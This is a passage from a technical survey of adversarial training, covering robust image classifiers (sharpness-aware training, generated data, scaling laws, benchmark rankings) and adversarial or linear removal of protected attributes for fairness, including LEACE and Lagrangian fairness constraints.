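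Training against weight changes favours settings that still work when the weights move slightly, on the theory that a network that depends on precise weights has probably fitted details of its training pictures. Added to TRADES, the method raised robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17% on the same type of network and slightly raised clean accuracy. When training included extra photographs, robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 rose only from 59.53% to 60.04%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

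The same two-level form can improve ordinary accuracy with no attack on the pictures at all. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising

$$\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+e),\qquad e\approx\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

where g is the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights. This is a one-step attack like FGSM, but on the weights and with a limit on Euclidean length. With a gradient of (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, it moves the two weights by 0.03 and 0.04, for a predicted rise in loss of 0.25. The program then computes a second gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original ones, so training takes about twice as much computation.

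According to an abstract by Chen, Hsieh and a colleague, indexed on Wizwand, sharpness-aware training raised the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer by 5.3 points. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns which to combine. *SAFER* (2025) uses sharpness-aware training for adversarial robustness, applying it only to the layers most prone to overfitting, and typically gains around 5% in both ordinary and robust accuracy.

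Researchers dispute why sharpness-aware minimisation works. The usual explanation is that it finds flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes raise the loss only slightly, and that networks in these regions do better on new data. But in a ReLU network, doubling the weights and offsets that feed a layer and halving the weights that leave it changes the measured flatness without changing any output. Flatness measured this way therefore cannot determine accuracy by itself.

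The method also works better when each small part of a batch gets its own weight change than when the whole batch shares one, although sharing one is closer to the stated objective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argued in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that existing theoretical bounds do not explain this. Chen and colleagues point instead to a side effect, fewer active units in the first few layers.

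### Training on generated pictures

Diffusion models brought the largest gains after 2020. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in small steps. For CIFAR-10, researchers train one on the dataset's 50,000 training pictures, generate millions more labeled pictures, and use them for adversarial training.

Training on generated images alone can work almost as well as training on a mix of generated and original images. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixes and tested it against a 40-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with only original images, 73.6% with only generated images, and 73.8% with nine generated images for every original one.

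It is odd that generated pictures help so much, since the generator learned only from data the classifier also has. Part of the explanation is probably that they reduce robust overfitting, because a network that rarely sees the same picture twice has little chance to memorise it. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated pictures without early stopping and kept the final network.

Robust accuracy depends on the number of generated images as well as the length of training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results in which a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy with one million generated images. Doubling the length of training added only 0.6 points. With 20 million images and six times the original training length, the model reached 67.31%.

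Researchers have mostly attributed the robustness gained from training on generated pictures to the quality of those pictures, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. Generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this leads the network to rely on fewer internal features. Their evidence is weak. The network needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 when trained without generated pictures.

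They also used the diffusion model during adversarial training, adding a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked picture towards the diffusion model's features for a lightly noised copy of the original. With no generated pictures, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 50 million generated pictures, it raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The loss term adds only about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10.

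### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted formulas to the loss. With perfect picture quality, the main formula is

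$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls as N and D grow (this β is unrelated to the β in TRADES). E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. For imperfect images, B and E also depend on quality. Bartoldson and colleagues varied image quality by changing the generator and the number of denoising steps, and found that better images gave lower losses.

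According to the formulas, the previous record network was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same budget, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. A larger budget produced the network with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, which they put at around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extends the fitted curve to nearly a billion times as much computation. It also assumes WideResNets and the training method of 2024, either of which could improve.

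To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify them. The three people did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

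Robustness tests rely on the assumption that no permitted change alters the right answer. Judging by these pictures, changes of up to 8 levels sometimes do. Excluding the invalid pictures would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

If people correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but the two figures measure different things. The attack was designed to fool the network, and nobody searched for changes that would fool the three people. An attack on a different network would produce different pictures. The agreement is suggestive, but a study of three team members cannot establish that 90% is the limit.

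### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which makes the loss of clean accuracy hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Robust networks | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to a similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
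|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, max-norm 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, max-norm 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the ordinary network also has a better design. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but Bunzel found published accuracies for exactly the same design in only 90 cases and used a related design in another 94. The last column excludes those 94 cases, which makes the most difference on CIFAR-100.

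The averages also include old and unsuccessful defences. One CIFAR-10 entry has 44.73% clean accuracy because its designers trained it for provable robustness, and AutoAttack reduces another entry's accuracy to zero. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail the best ordinary one by an average of 5.85 points in clean accuracy, about half the average gap for all entries. The 2023 network with 93.25% clean accuracy is 2.1 points below its substitute, an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34%.

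That smaller gap may understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. The 2023 network trained on 50 million generated pictures that the ordinary one did not have, and those pictures might have made the ordinary network more accurate too. A fair test would train the same design on the same pictures with and without an adversary.

### Which network leads?

Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy, but RobustBench lists 73.10% for the same network and places it second. Bunzel used the score from standard AutoAttack, while RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any recorded attack has produced.

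MeanSparse is added to a network that has already had adversarial training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which is meant to remove small disturbances caused by an attack. But within that range, the output of this step no longer changes with its input, which masks the gradient. The stronger attack gets around this by using a substitute gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

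RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100:

| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Robust accuracy without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappears and the modified network scores slightly or clearly below the original. The change in ranking doesn't affect Bunzel's figures for clean accuracy.

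RobustBench's standings are also out of date. As of April 2026, the leader was still the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The large vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reaches 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. It trained for 10,000 passes, five times as long as their baseline. AutoAttack is a more reliable test of this transformer than of MeanSparse, because the transformer is a standard design with no added step that blocks gradients.

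In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaced the last stage of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. These figures come from only a quarter of the test images. The typical examples also depend partly on the network's own predictions for the other images in the batch, so a tiny change to the input can change them abruptly.

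Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradients, and therefore also attacked two smoother versions of the network and used a gradient-free attack. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive test, but MeanSparse also seemed to add more than a percentage point until a better attack removed the gain. The vision transformer's 74.97% therefore remains the best figure directly comparable with the earlier ones.

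## Removing a protected attribute with a second network

Adversarial training can also hide a personal attribute, such as sex. A second network is trained to predict the attribute from what the main model computes about a person, while the main model is trained to do its own task well and keep those predictions no better than chance.

### Two traditions with one name

"Adversarial training" refers to two lines of research with the same min-max form. In research on robust image models, the adversary runs a new search for a change to each input. In the other line, the adversary is a second network with its own weights, which improve throughout training. This network is limited only by its design and the data it receives.

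Ian Goodfellow was the first author of a founding paper in each tradition, both from 2014. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator G, which turns random noise z into pictures, against a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a picture is real:

$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1-D(G(z)))]$$

If a picture is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones, the best discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the best discriminator gives every picture a probability of 0.5, and this is the generator's only optimal solution. The proof that training reaches this solution assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step. That would take too much computation in practice, so Goodfellow and his co-authors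 updated the two networks in turn, one step each. They warned that a generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator can turn many different noise inputs into the same picture.

### Reversing the gradient

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) used a rival network to help a classifier trained on labelled images from one source, such as computer graphics, work on unlabelled images from another, such as real photographs. Their network first computes a list of internal features. A label predictor uses these features to classify the image, and the rival network, called a domain classifier, uses them to predict which source the image came from. If the domain classifier can't distinguish the sources, the features are similar for both, and a label predictor trained on one has a good chance of working on the other.

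Replacing "synthetic or real" with "woman or man" turns this into a method for fairness. Let F(x) be the features, c the label predictor, a the adversary and z the protected attribute:

$$\min_{F,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(c(F(x)),y)-\lambda\,L(a(F(x)),z)\big]$$

The adversary raises this total by predicting z well, which lowers its own loss. The number λ sets the trade-off between the model's accuracy and how well it hides z.

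Ganin and Lempitsky solved the problem with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the features and the adversary. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary's weights receive the ordinary gradient, which improves its predictions, while the weights that compute the features receive the reversed gradient, which makes those predictions harder. A single backward pass therefore trains the feature extractor, the adversary and the main predictor together. This takes little compute, but the adversary gets only one step for each step of the features, so it may be far from optimal.

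In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a model with gradient reversal to predict whether people in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, earn more than $50,000 a year. They pointed out that the kind of fairness the model learns depends on which examples the adversary trains on. If the adversary trains on everyone, the features have to hide sex altogether, which gives demographic parity. If it trains only on high earners, the features have to hide sex only within that group, which gives equality of opportunity, the half of equalised odds that requires equal true positive rates.

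The experimental results were consistent with this. Training the adversary on high earners did most to equalise the model's accuracy for high earners, and training it on low earners did most for low earners. The adversary also had a much stronger and steadier effect when trained on equal numbers of women and men than on the natural mix, which was 67% men, though the model lost more accuracy. In most cases, 500 people of known sex, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to make a significant difference. This is useful because many companies don't know the sex or race of most of their users.

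### What the adversary sees

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its internal features. For demographic parity, the prediction is the adversary's only input. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label. (In both cases it reads the predicted probability, because a bare yes or no has no useful gradient.)

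The bank in the earlier lending example shows why the extra input matters. It approves 56 of 100 women and 38 of 100 men, and it satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. An adversary that sees only the decisions can guess "woman" for everyone approved and "man" for everyone rejected, and be right about 118 of the 200 applicants, or 59%. Because this is better than the 50% it would get without the decisions, training pushes the approval rates together.

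An adversary that also sees who would repay can guess "woman" for those who would and "man" for those who would default. It guesses correctly for 130 of the 200 applicants, or 65%. It would do just as well without the bank's decisions, because they add no information about sex once repayment is known. Training therefore does not change the decisions. Judging fairness requires measuring how much the model's output improves the adversary's accuracy, not just the accuracy itself.

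Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs doesn't achieve demographic parity if other inputs are correlated with it. Zhang and his co-authors illustrated this with artificial data, in which each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 and has a measurement u that averages one point higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave u and r a weight of 0.7 each. With an adversary for demographic parity, the weights became 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r, so the model in effect subtracts each group's average from u. This requires the group as an input, and it gives different scores to two people from different groups with the same u.

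### An update that never helps the adversary

Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. Zhang and colleagues move the predictor's weights a small step against

$$g-\mathrm{proj}_h\,g-\alpha h,\qquad \mathrm{proj}_h\,g=\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

The projection term removes the part of g that lies along h. The last term pushes the adversary's loss up, with a strength set by α.

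Suppose g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. The projection of g onto h is (3, 0). The changes in loss below are for a step size of 0.01.

| Update rule | Gradient used | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's gradient alone | (3, 1) | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Without projection | (2, 1) | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Projection, but α = 0 | (0, 1) | −0.01 | 0 |
| Full rule | (−1, 1) | +0.02 | +0.01 |

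Without the projection, the step is the one that gradient reversal would take with λ = 1. It lowers the adversary's loss, making the attribute easier to guess, because the reversed gradient's push of strength 1 is too weak to cancel the predictor's push of strength 3 in the opposite direction. The full rule behaves like gradient reversal with λ recalculated at each step, and here λ is 4. To first order, it always raises the adversary's loss by α‖h‖² times the step size, whatever the predictor's gradient is.

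The last row also shows the price, since the predictor's loss goes up. When accuracy and concealment conflict, this rule gives priority to concealment.

### What the proofs assume

Zhang and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, the adversary ends up gaining nothing from the prediction. Let W be the predictor's weights and U the adversary's, with W\* and U\* their values when training has converged. Let W₀ be weights that make the predictor give everyone the same answer, and U₀ weights that make the adversary ignore the prediction and guess as well as it can without it. Then the adversary's loss satisfies

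$$L_A(W^*,U_0)\ge L_A(W^*,U^*)\ge L_A(W_0,U^*)\ge L_A(W_0,U_0)=L_A(W^*,U_0)$$

The first inequality holds because the adversary would otherwise move towards U₀, and the second because the predictor would otherwise move towards W₀. The third holds because U₀ is the best choice when the prediction is constant. The final equality holds because an adversary that ignores the prediction has the same loss whatever the predictor does. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the adversary's loss is no lower than it would be without the prediction.

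The argument assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss is smooth, convex in U and concave in W. The paper states that the loss does not meet these conditions for most neural networks.

Two further propositions show when an adversary's failure to guess a protected attribute implies fairness. With equal numbers of women and men, the lowest average loss for guessing sex without any information is ln 2, or 0.693. In the lending example, the best possible adversary uses the bank's decisions to reduce this to 0.677. If even the best possible adversary can't get below 0.693, the decisions must be independent of sex, which is demographic parity. The same reasoning gives equalised odds when the adversary also sees the true label. Both results require the best possible adversary, because a weak one may fail to guess sex from predictions that reveal it, and a linear one can rule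 out only linear relationships.

### The income experiment

Zhang and his co-authors tested their method for equalised odds on the Adult dataset, with logistic regression as the predictor. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. A false positive here is a low earner whom the model classifies as a high earner.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.0248 | 0.0647 | 0.0917 | 0.0701 |
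| False negative rate | 0.4492 | 0.4458 | 0.3667 | 0.4349 |
| Wrong predictions | 385 of 5,421 | 576 of 5,421 | 1,891 of 10,860 | 1,949 of 10,860 |

The error rates for men and women became nearly equal, largely because the lower rate for each type of error rose. The false positive rate for women more than doubled, while the rate for men fell by about two percentage points. The gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the model missed 222 more high-earning men, while it found only two more high-earning women. Women make up a third of the test set but account for 191 of the 249 additional errors.

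Whether this harms women depends on how the predictions are used. If a bank offers credit to predicted high earners, it will offer 193 more low-earning women credit that they may or may not be able to afford. The model still does not achieve demographic parity, because it predicts a high income for 11.8% of women and 21.9% of men.

Neither remaining difference in error rates is statistically significant. But the test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so a true gap of four percentage points in false negative rates could easily go undetected.

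Training was also unstable. At first it often got stuck at models closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. The remedy was to increase α as the square root of the number of steps taken, which gradually raised the pressure to fool the adversary, and to shrink the predictor's step size in inverse proportion to that number. At step 10,000, α is 100, but the product of α and the step size has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value, which keeps the updates from diverging. Even so, the paper calls the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and reports that poor settings quickly make it diverge.

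### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a protected attribute can remain in a network's representation even when the adversary does no better than chance at predicting it. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to hide the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%.

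For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its internal features. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

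| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The adversary scored around 50% in every case. Adversarial training removed some information, reducing the attacker's advantage over chance by more than half for sentiment and race, but by only about a sixth for gender.

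The likely reason is that the features and the adversary change together during training. The features only have to defeat the adversary's current weights, and by the time the adversary has adapted, they have changed again, whereas the attacker trains on fixed features. The failure resembles gradient masking, and it means that the adversary falls short of the best possible one, which the fairness propositions require.

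Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers trained and tested entirely on messages from the training set still recovered the attributes, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%. This ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the network had hidden race only in the messages it had memorised. The messages that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which suggests that some of these words appeared too seldom for training to remove their link to one group.

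Enlarging the adversary helped for gender and age but not for sentiment and race. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on sentiment and race, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. Setting λ to 5 also reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that anyone using the method must check it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

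Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial removal to images in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained attackers to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from another network's predictions about the objects or actions shown. Adversarial removal lowered the attackers' accuracy from 70.5% to 64.9% for objects and from 76.9% to 62.7% for actions. Some of the remaining accuracy was unavoidable because the correct labels themselves carry information about gender. In the object photographs, for example, plates appear more often with women. If a model had made the same number of mistakes at random, an attacker could still have guessed gender with 60.4% accuracy for objects and 56.0% for actions. Wang and colleagues treated their measurements as lower bounds, since a better attacker might recover more.

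### Erasing an attribute by formula

Training two networks against each other is difficult, so several researchers have restricted the adversary to linear models, which makes the problem much easier. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from a trained network's features, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the attribute and a limited linear edit of the features is chosen to prevent it.

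In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) solved the linear problem exactly. They proved that no linear model can predict the attribute with a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average features. The "if" direction has a short proof. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a group's average loss is at least the loss of its average prediction. A linear model's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average features. So if all groups have the same average features, the model can do no better than making that one prediction for everyone.

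LEACE is the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal. For two groups, the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d$$

where d is the difference between the two groups' average features, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Suppose that there are two features with overall averages of zero, and that the groups differ only in the average of the first. If the features are uncorrelated, LEACE sets the first to zero. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it replaces the first with half the second, which is the best linear guess at its value from the feature that doesn't differ between groups. This preserves more of the original data than a zero would.

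Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using features from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance and ran about 100 times faster than RLACE, which came close to the same result. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited features, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalises a linear model's average score across groups, which is a form of demographic parity. This does not guarantee equal true positive rates.

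Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, compared INLP and RLACE with a different use of a second network. Their network also predicts the protected attribute, but instead of reversing its gradient, they give less weight in training to examples where its prediction is confidently right. On the Twitter task with sentiment and race, using BERT, this gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness:

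| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 0.267 |
| INLP | 75.6% | 0.196 |
| RLACE | 73.5% | 0.142 |
| Reweighting | 76.2% | 0.124 |

The ranking depends on the model. With DeBERTa, another language model, RLACE had a slightly smaller gap than reweighting. INLP had by far the smallest gap (0.086), but its accuracy fell to 63.3%.

Linear erasure does not protect against non-linear models. Suppose a feature is −1 for half the women, 1 for the other half and 0 for all men. Both groups have the same average, so logistic regression cannot use the feature to tell them apart, but squaring it separates them perfectly. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that people who receive supposedly fair data may recover the attribute with more powerful models than those used to hide it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking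 every non-linear model without ruining the features is computationally infeasible, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even a perfect linear eraser can have the wrong target. Suppose a hospital shares features computed from chest X-rays so others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The features may also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, and so something about their treatment. In the paper's 19,237 X-rays, 88% of those with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore make a good guess about the tube, and no edit to the features can prevent that. The hospital can hope to hide only the additional information the features carry about the tube among patients with the same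 diagnosis.

Global erasure, as in LEACE, can't achieve this without destroying the features' linear usefulness for diagnosis. A linear diagnostic score might average s₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and s₀ for those without, whether or not they have a tube. Its average is then 0.88s₁ + 0.12s₀ for patients with a tube and 0.11s₁ + 0.89s₀ for patients without one, a difference of 0.77(s₁ − s₀). Global erasure forces this difference to zero, so s₁ must equal s₀, and the score's average is the same with or without a pneumothorax. After global erasure, any linear score that remains useful must therefore differ on average between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. This is the linear form of the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds.

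He and colleagues measured leakage as the probability that an attacker ranks a random X-ray with a tube above a random one without, so 0.5 is chance. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker scored 0.870 before erasure with LEACE and still scored 0.771 afterward. Two other checks miss this leakage and suggest that the features are safe to share. After erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attack on new X-rays scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 an attacker could score from the diagnosis alone.

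TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. On the same measure, a linear classifier's score for detecting pneumothorax was 0.907 with the original features, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. The attacker's score within a diagnosis hardly changed, at 0.767. TC-LEACE therefore harms detection much less than LEACE but hides the tube no better, because most of the remaining leakage is non-linear.

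The medical evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four networks. Among people with the same task label, attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their advantage over chance after LEACE. TC-LEACE reduced the loss of usefulness mainly for strongly associated attributes, and its average benefit across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

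## Fairness constraints as a game between learner and auditor

A developer can state the fairness rule as a constraint, such as a maximum gap in approval rates, and look for the most accurate model that satisfies it. This approach doesn't need a second network to guess an applicant's sex, but it is still a min-max problem, in which the adversary, usually called the auditor, chooses how heavily to penalise the learner for breaking each constraint.

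### From a constraint to a game

Suppose a bank has two lending models. The lopsided model has 10% error and approves women 18 percentage points more often than men. The even model has 16% error and no gap. The bank will accept a gap of at most 6 points. The Lagrangian adds the violation to the error, multiplied by a number λ ≥ 0 called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L=\text{error}+\lambda\,(\text{gap}-0.06)$$

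The learner picks the model to minimize L, and the auditor picks λ to maximize it. If a model breaks the constraint, the auditor can raise L without limit, so the learner must avoid that model. If a model satisfies the constraint, the auditor's best choice is λ = 0, so L equals the model's error. The min-max problem therefore has the same solution as the constrained problem.

| λ | L for the lopsided model | L for the even model |
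|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

If the learner must choose a single model, the players never reach an equilibrium. When λ is below 1/3, the learner prefers the lopsided model, so the auditor raises λ. When λ is above 1/3, the learner prefers the even model, which is well within the limit, so the auditor lowers λ again.

The learner and auditor can reach a stable outcome if the learner may choose a model at random for each applicant. Using the lopsided model a third of the time gives an average gap of 6 points and an average error of 14%, two points lower than the even model's error. With λ at 1/3, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, which makes this a saddle point. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which error falls as the allowed gap grows, so each extra point of gap that the bank allowed would lower the error by a third of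 a point.

### Reweighting the training data

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) built a general method on this game. It works with any classification algorithm that accepts a weight for each training example, and with any rule that limits average decisions within fixed groups of people. This includes demographic parity and equalised odds but not calibration, because calibration concerns the people who received a particular prediction, and that group changes with the model.

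For demographic parity, the method compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be twice the stated bound, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out. In the earlier lending example, the bank approves 56% of women, 38% of men and 47% of all applicants. Each group is 9 points from the overall rate, but the two groups are 18 points apart.

Suppose half the applicants are women and the auditor puts a multiplier of 0.1 on the constraint that women's approval rate must not exceed the overall rate. The learner's loss for approving a woman then rises by 0.1, and its loss for approving a man falls by 0.1.

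| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who would repay | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Woman who would default | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Man who would repay | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Man who would default | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Each example's training label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. The learner only has to train an ordinary classifier on these weighted examples. If the multiplier rose to 1.2, approving a woman who would repay would cost more than rejecting her, so her training label would be "reject", with a weight of 0.2.

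The auditor updates its multipliers by a rule called exponentiated gradient:

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta\,(\text{violation of constraint }k)$$

Each θ starts at zero, η is the step size and B caps the sum of the multipliers. With B = 1 and η = 1, the bank's single multiplier starts at 0.5. The learner picks the even model, which is 0.06 inside the limit, so θ falls by 0.06 per round. After 12 rounds λ has dropped to 0.327, and the learner switches to the lopsided model, which raises θ by 0.12. From then on it picks the even model twice for every time it picks the lopsided one. The method returns a random choice among the models from all rounds, and the lopsided model's share of the rounds approaches one third, which matches the mixture found above.

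The number of rounds needed is at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\ln(K+1)}{\nu^2}$$

where K is the number of constraints, ρ is the largest violation by any single classifier and ν is the most that either player could still gain by changing its choice. The number of constraints matters little. For demographic parity, going from 2 groups to 1,000 multiplies the bound by less than five. The cap matters more, since it allows a remaining violation of up to (1 + 2ν)/B and halving that roughly quadruples the rounds.

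Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and decision trees on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people. On test data, it matched or beat three older methods, within statistical uncertainty. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on Dutch census data. One older method, which adjusts a finished classifier's outputs, removed disparity just as well but sometimes made more errors. It also needs each applicant's protected attribute to make a decision, whereas the new method needs the attribute only in training.

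A randomised classifier can approve one applicant and reject another with an identical record, which would be hard to justify to the rejected applicant. It is also awkward for large networks because, as *FIFA* (2022) notes, the program has to store every intermediate model. Agarwal and colleagues offer an alternative that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the single best model. The grid has one dimension for two groups under demographic parity, but six for four groups under equalised odds, which they considered impractical to search.

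### Fair to each attribute, unfair to the combination

A lending model can satisfy constraints on sex and on race and still treat some combinations of the two very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave an example with four equally large groups. With invented colours in place of races, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
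| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both colours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks sex and colour separately finds nothing wrong, although the model rejects every blue woman and every green man.

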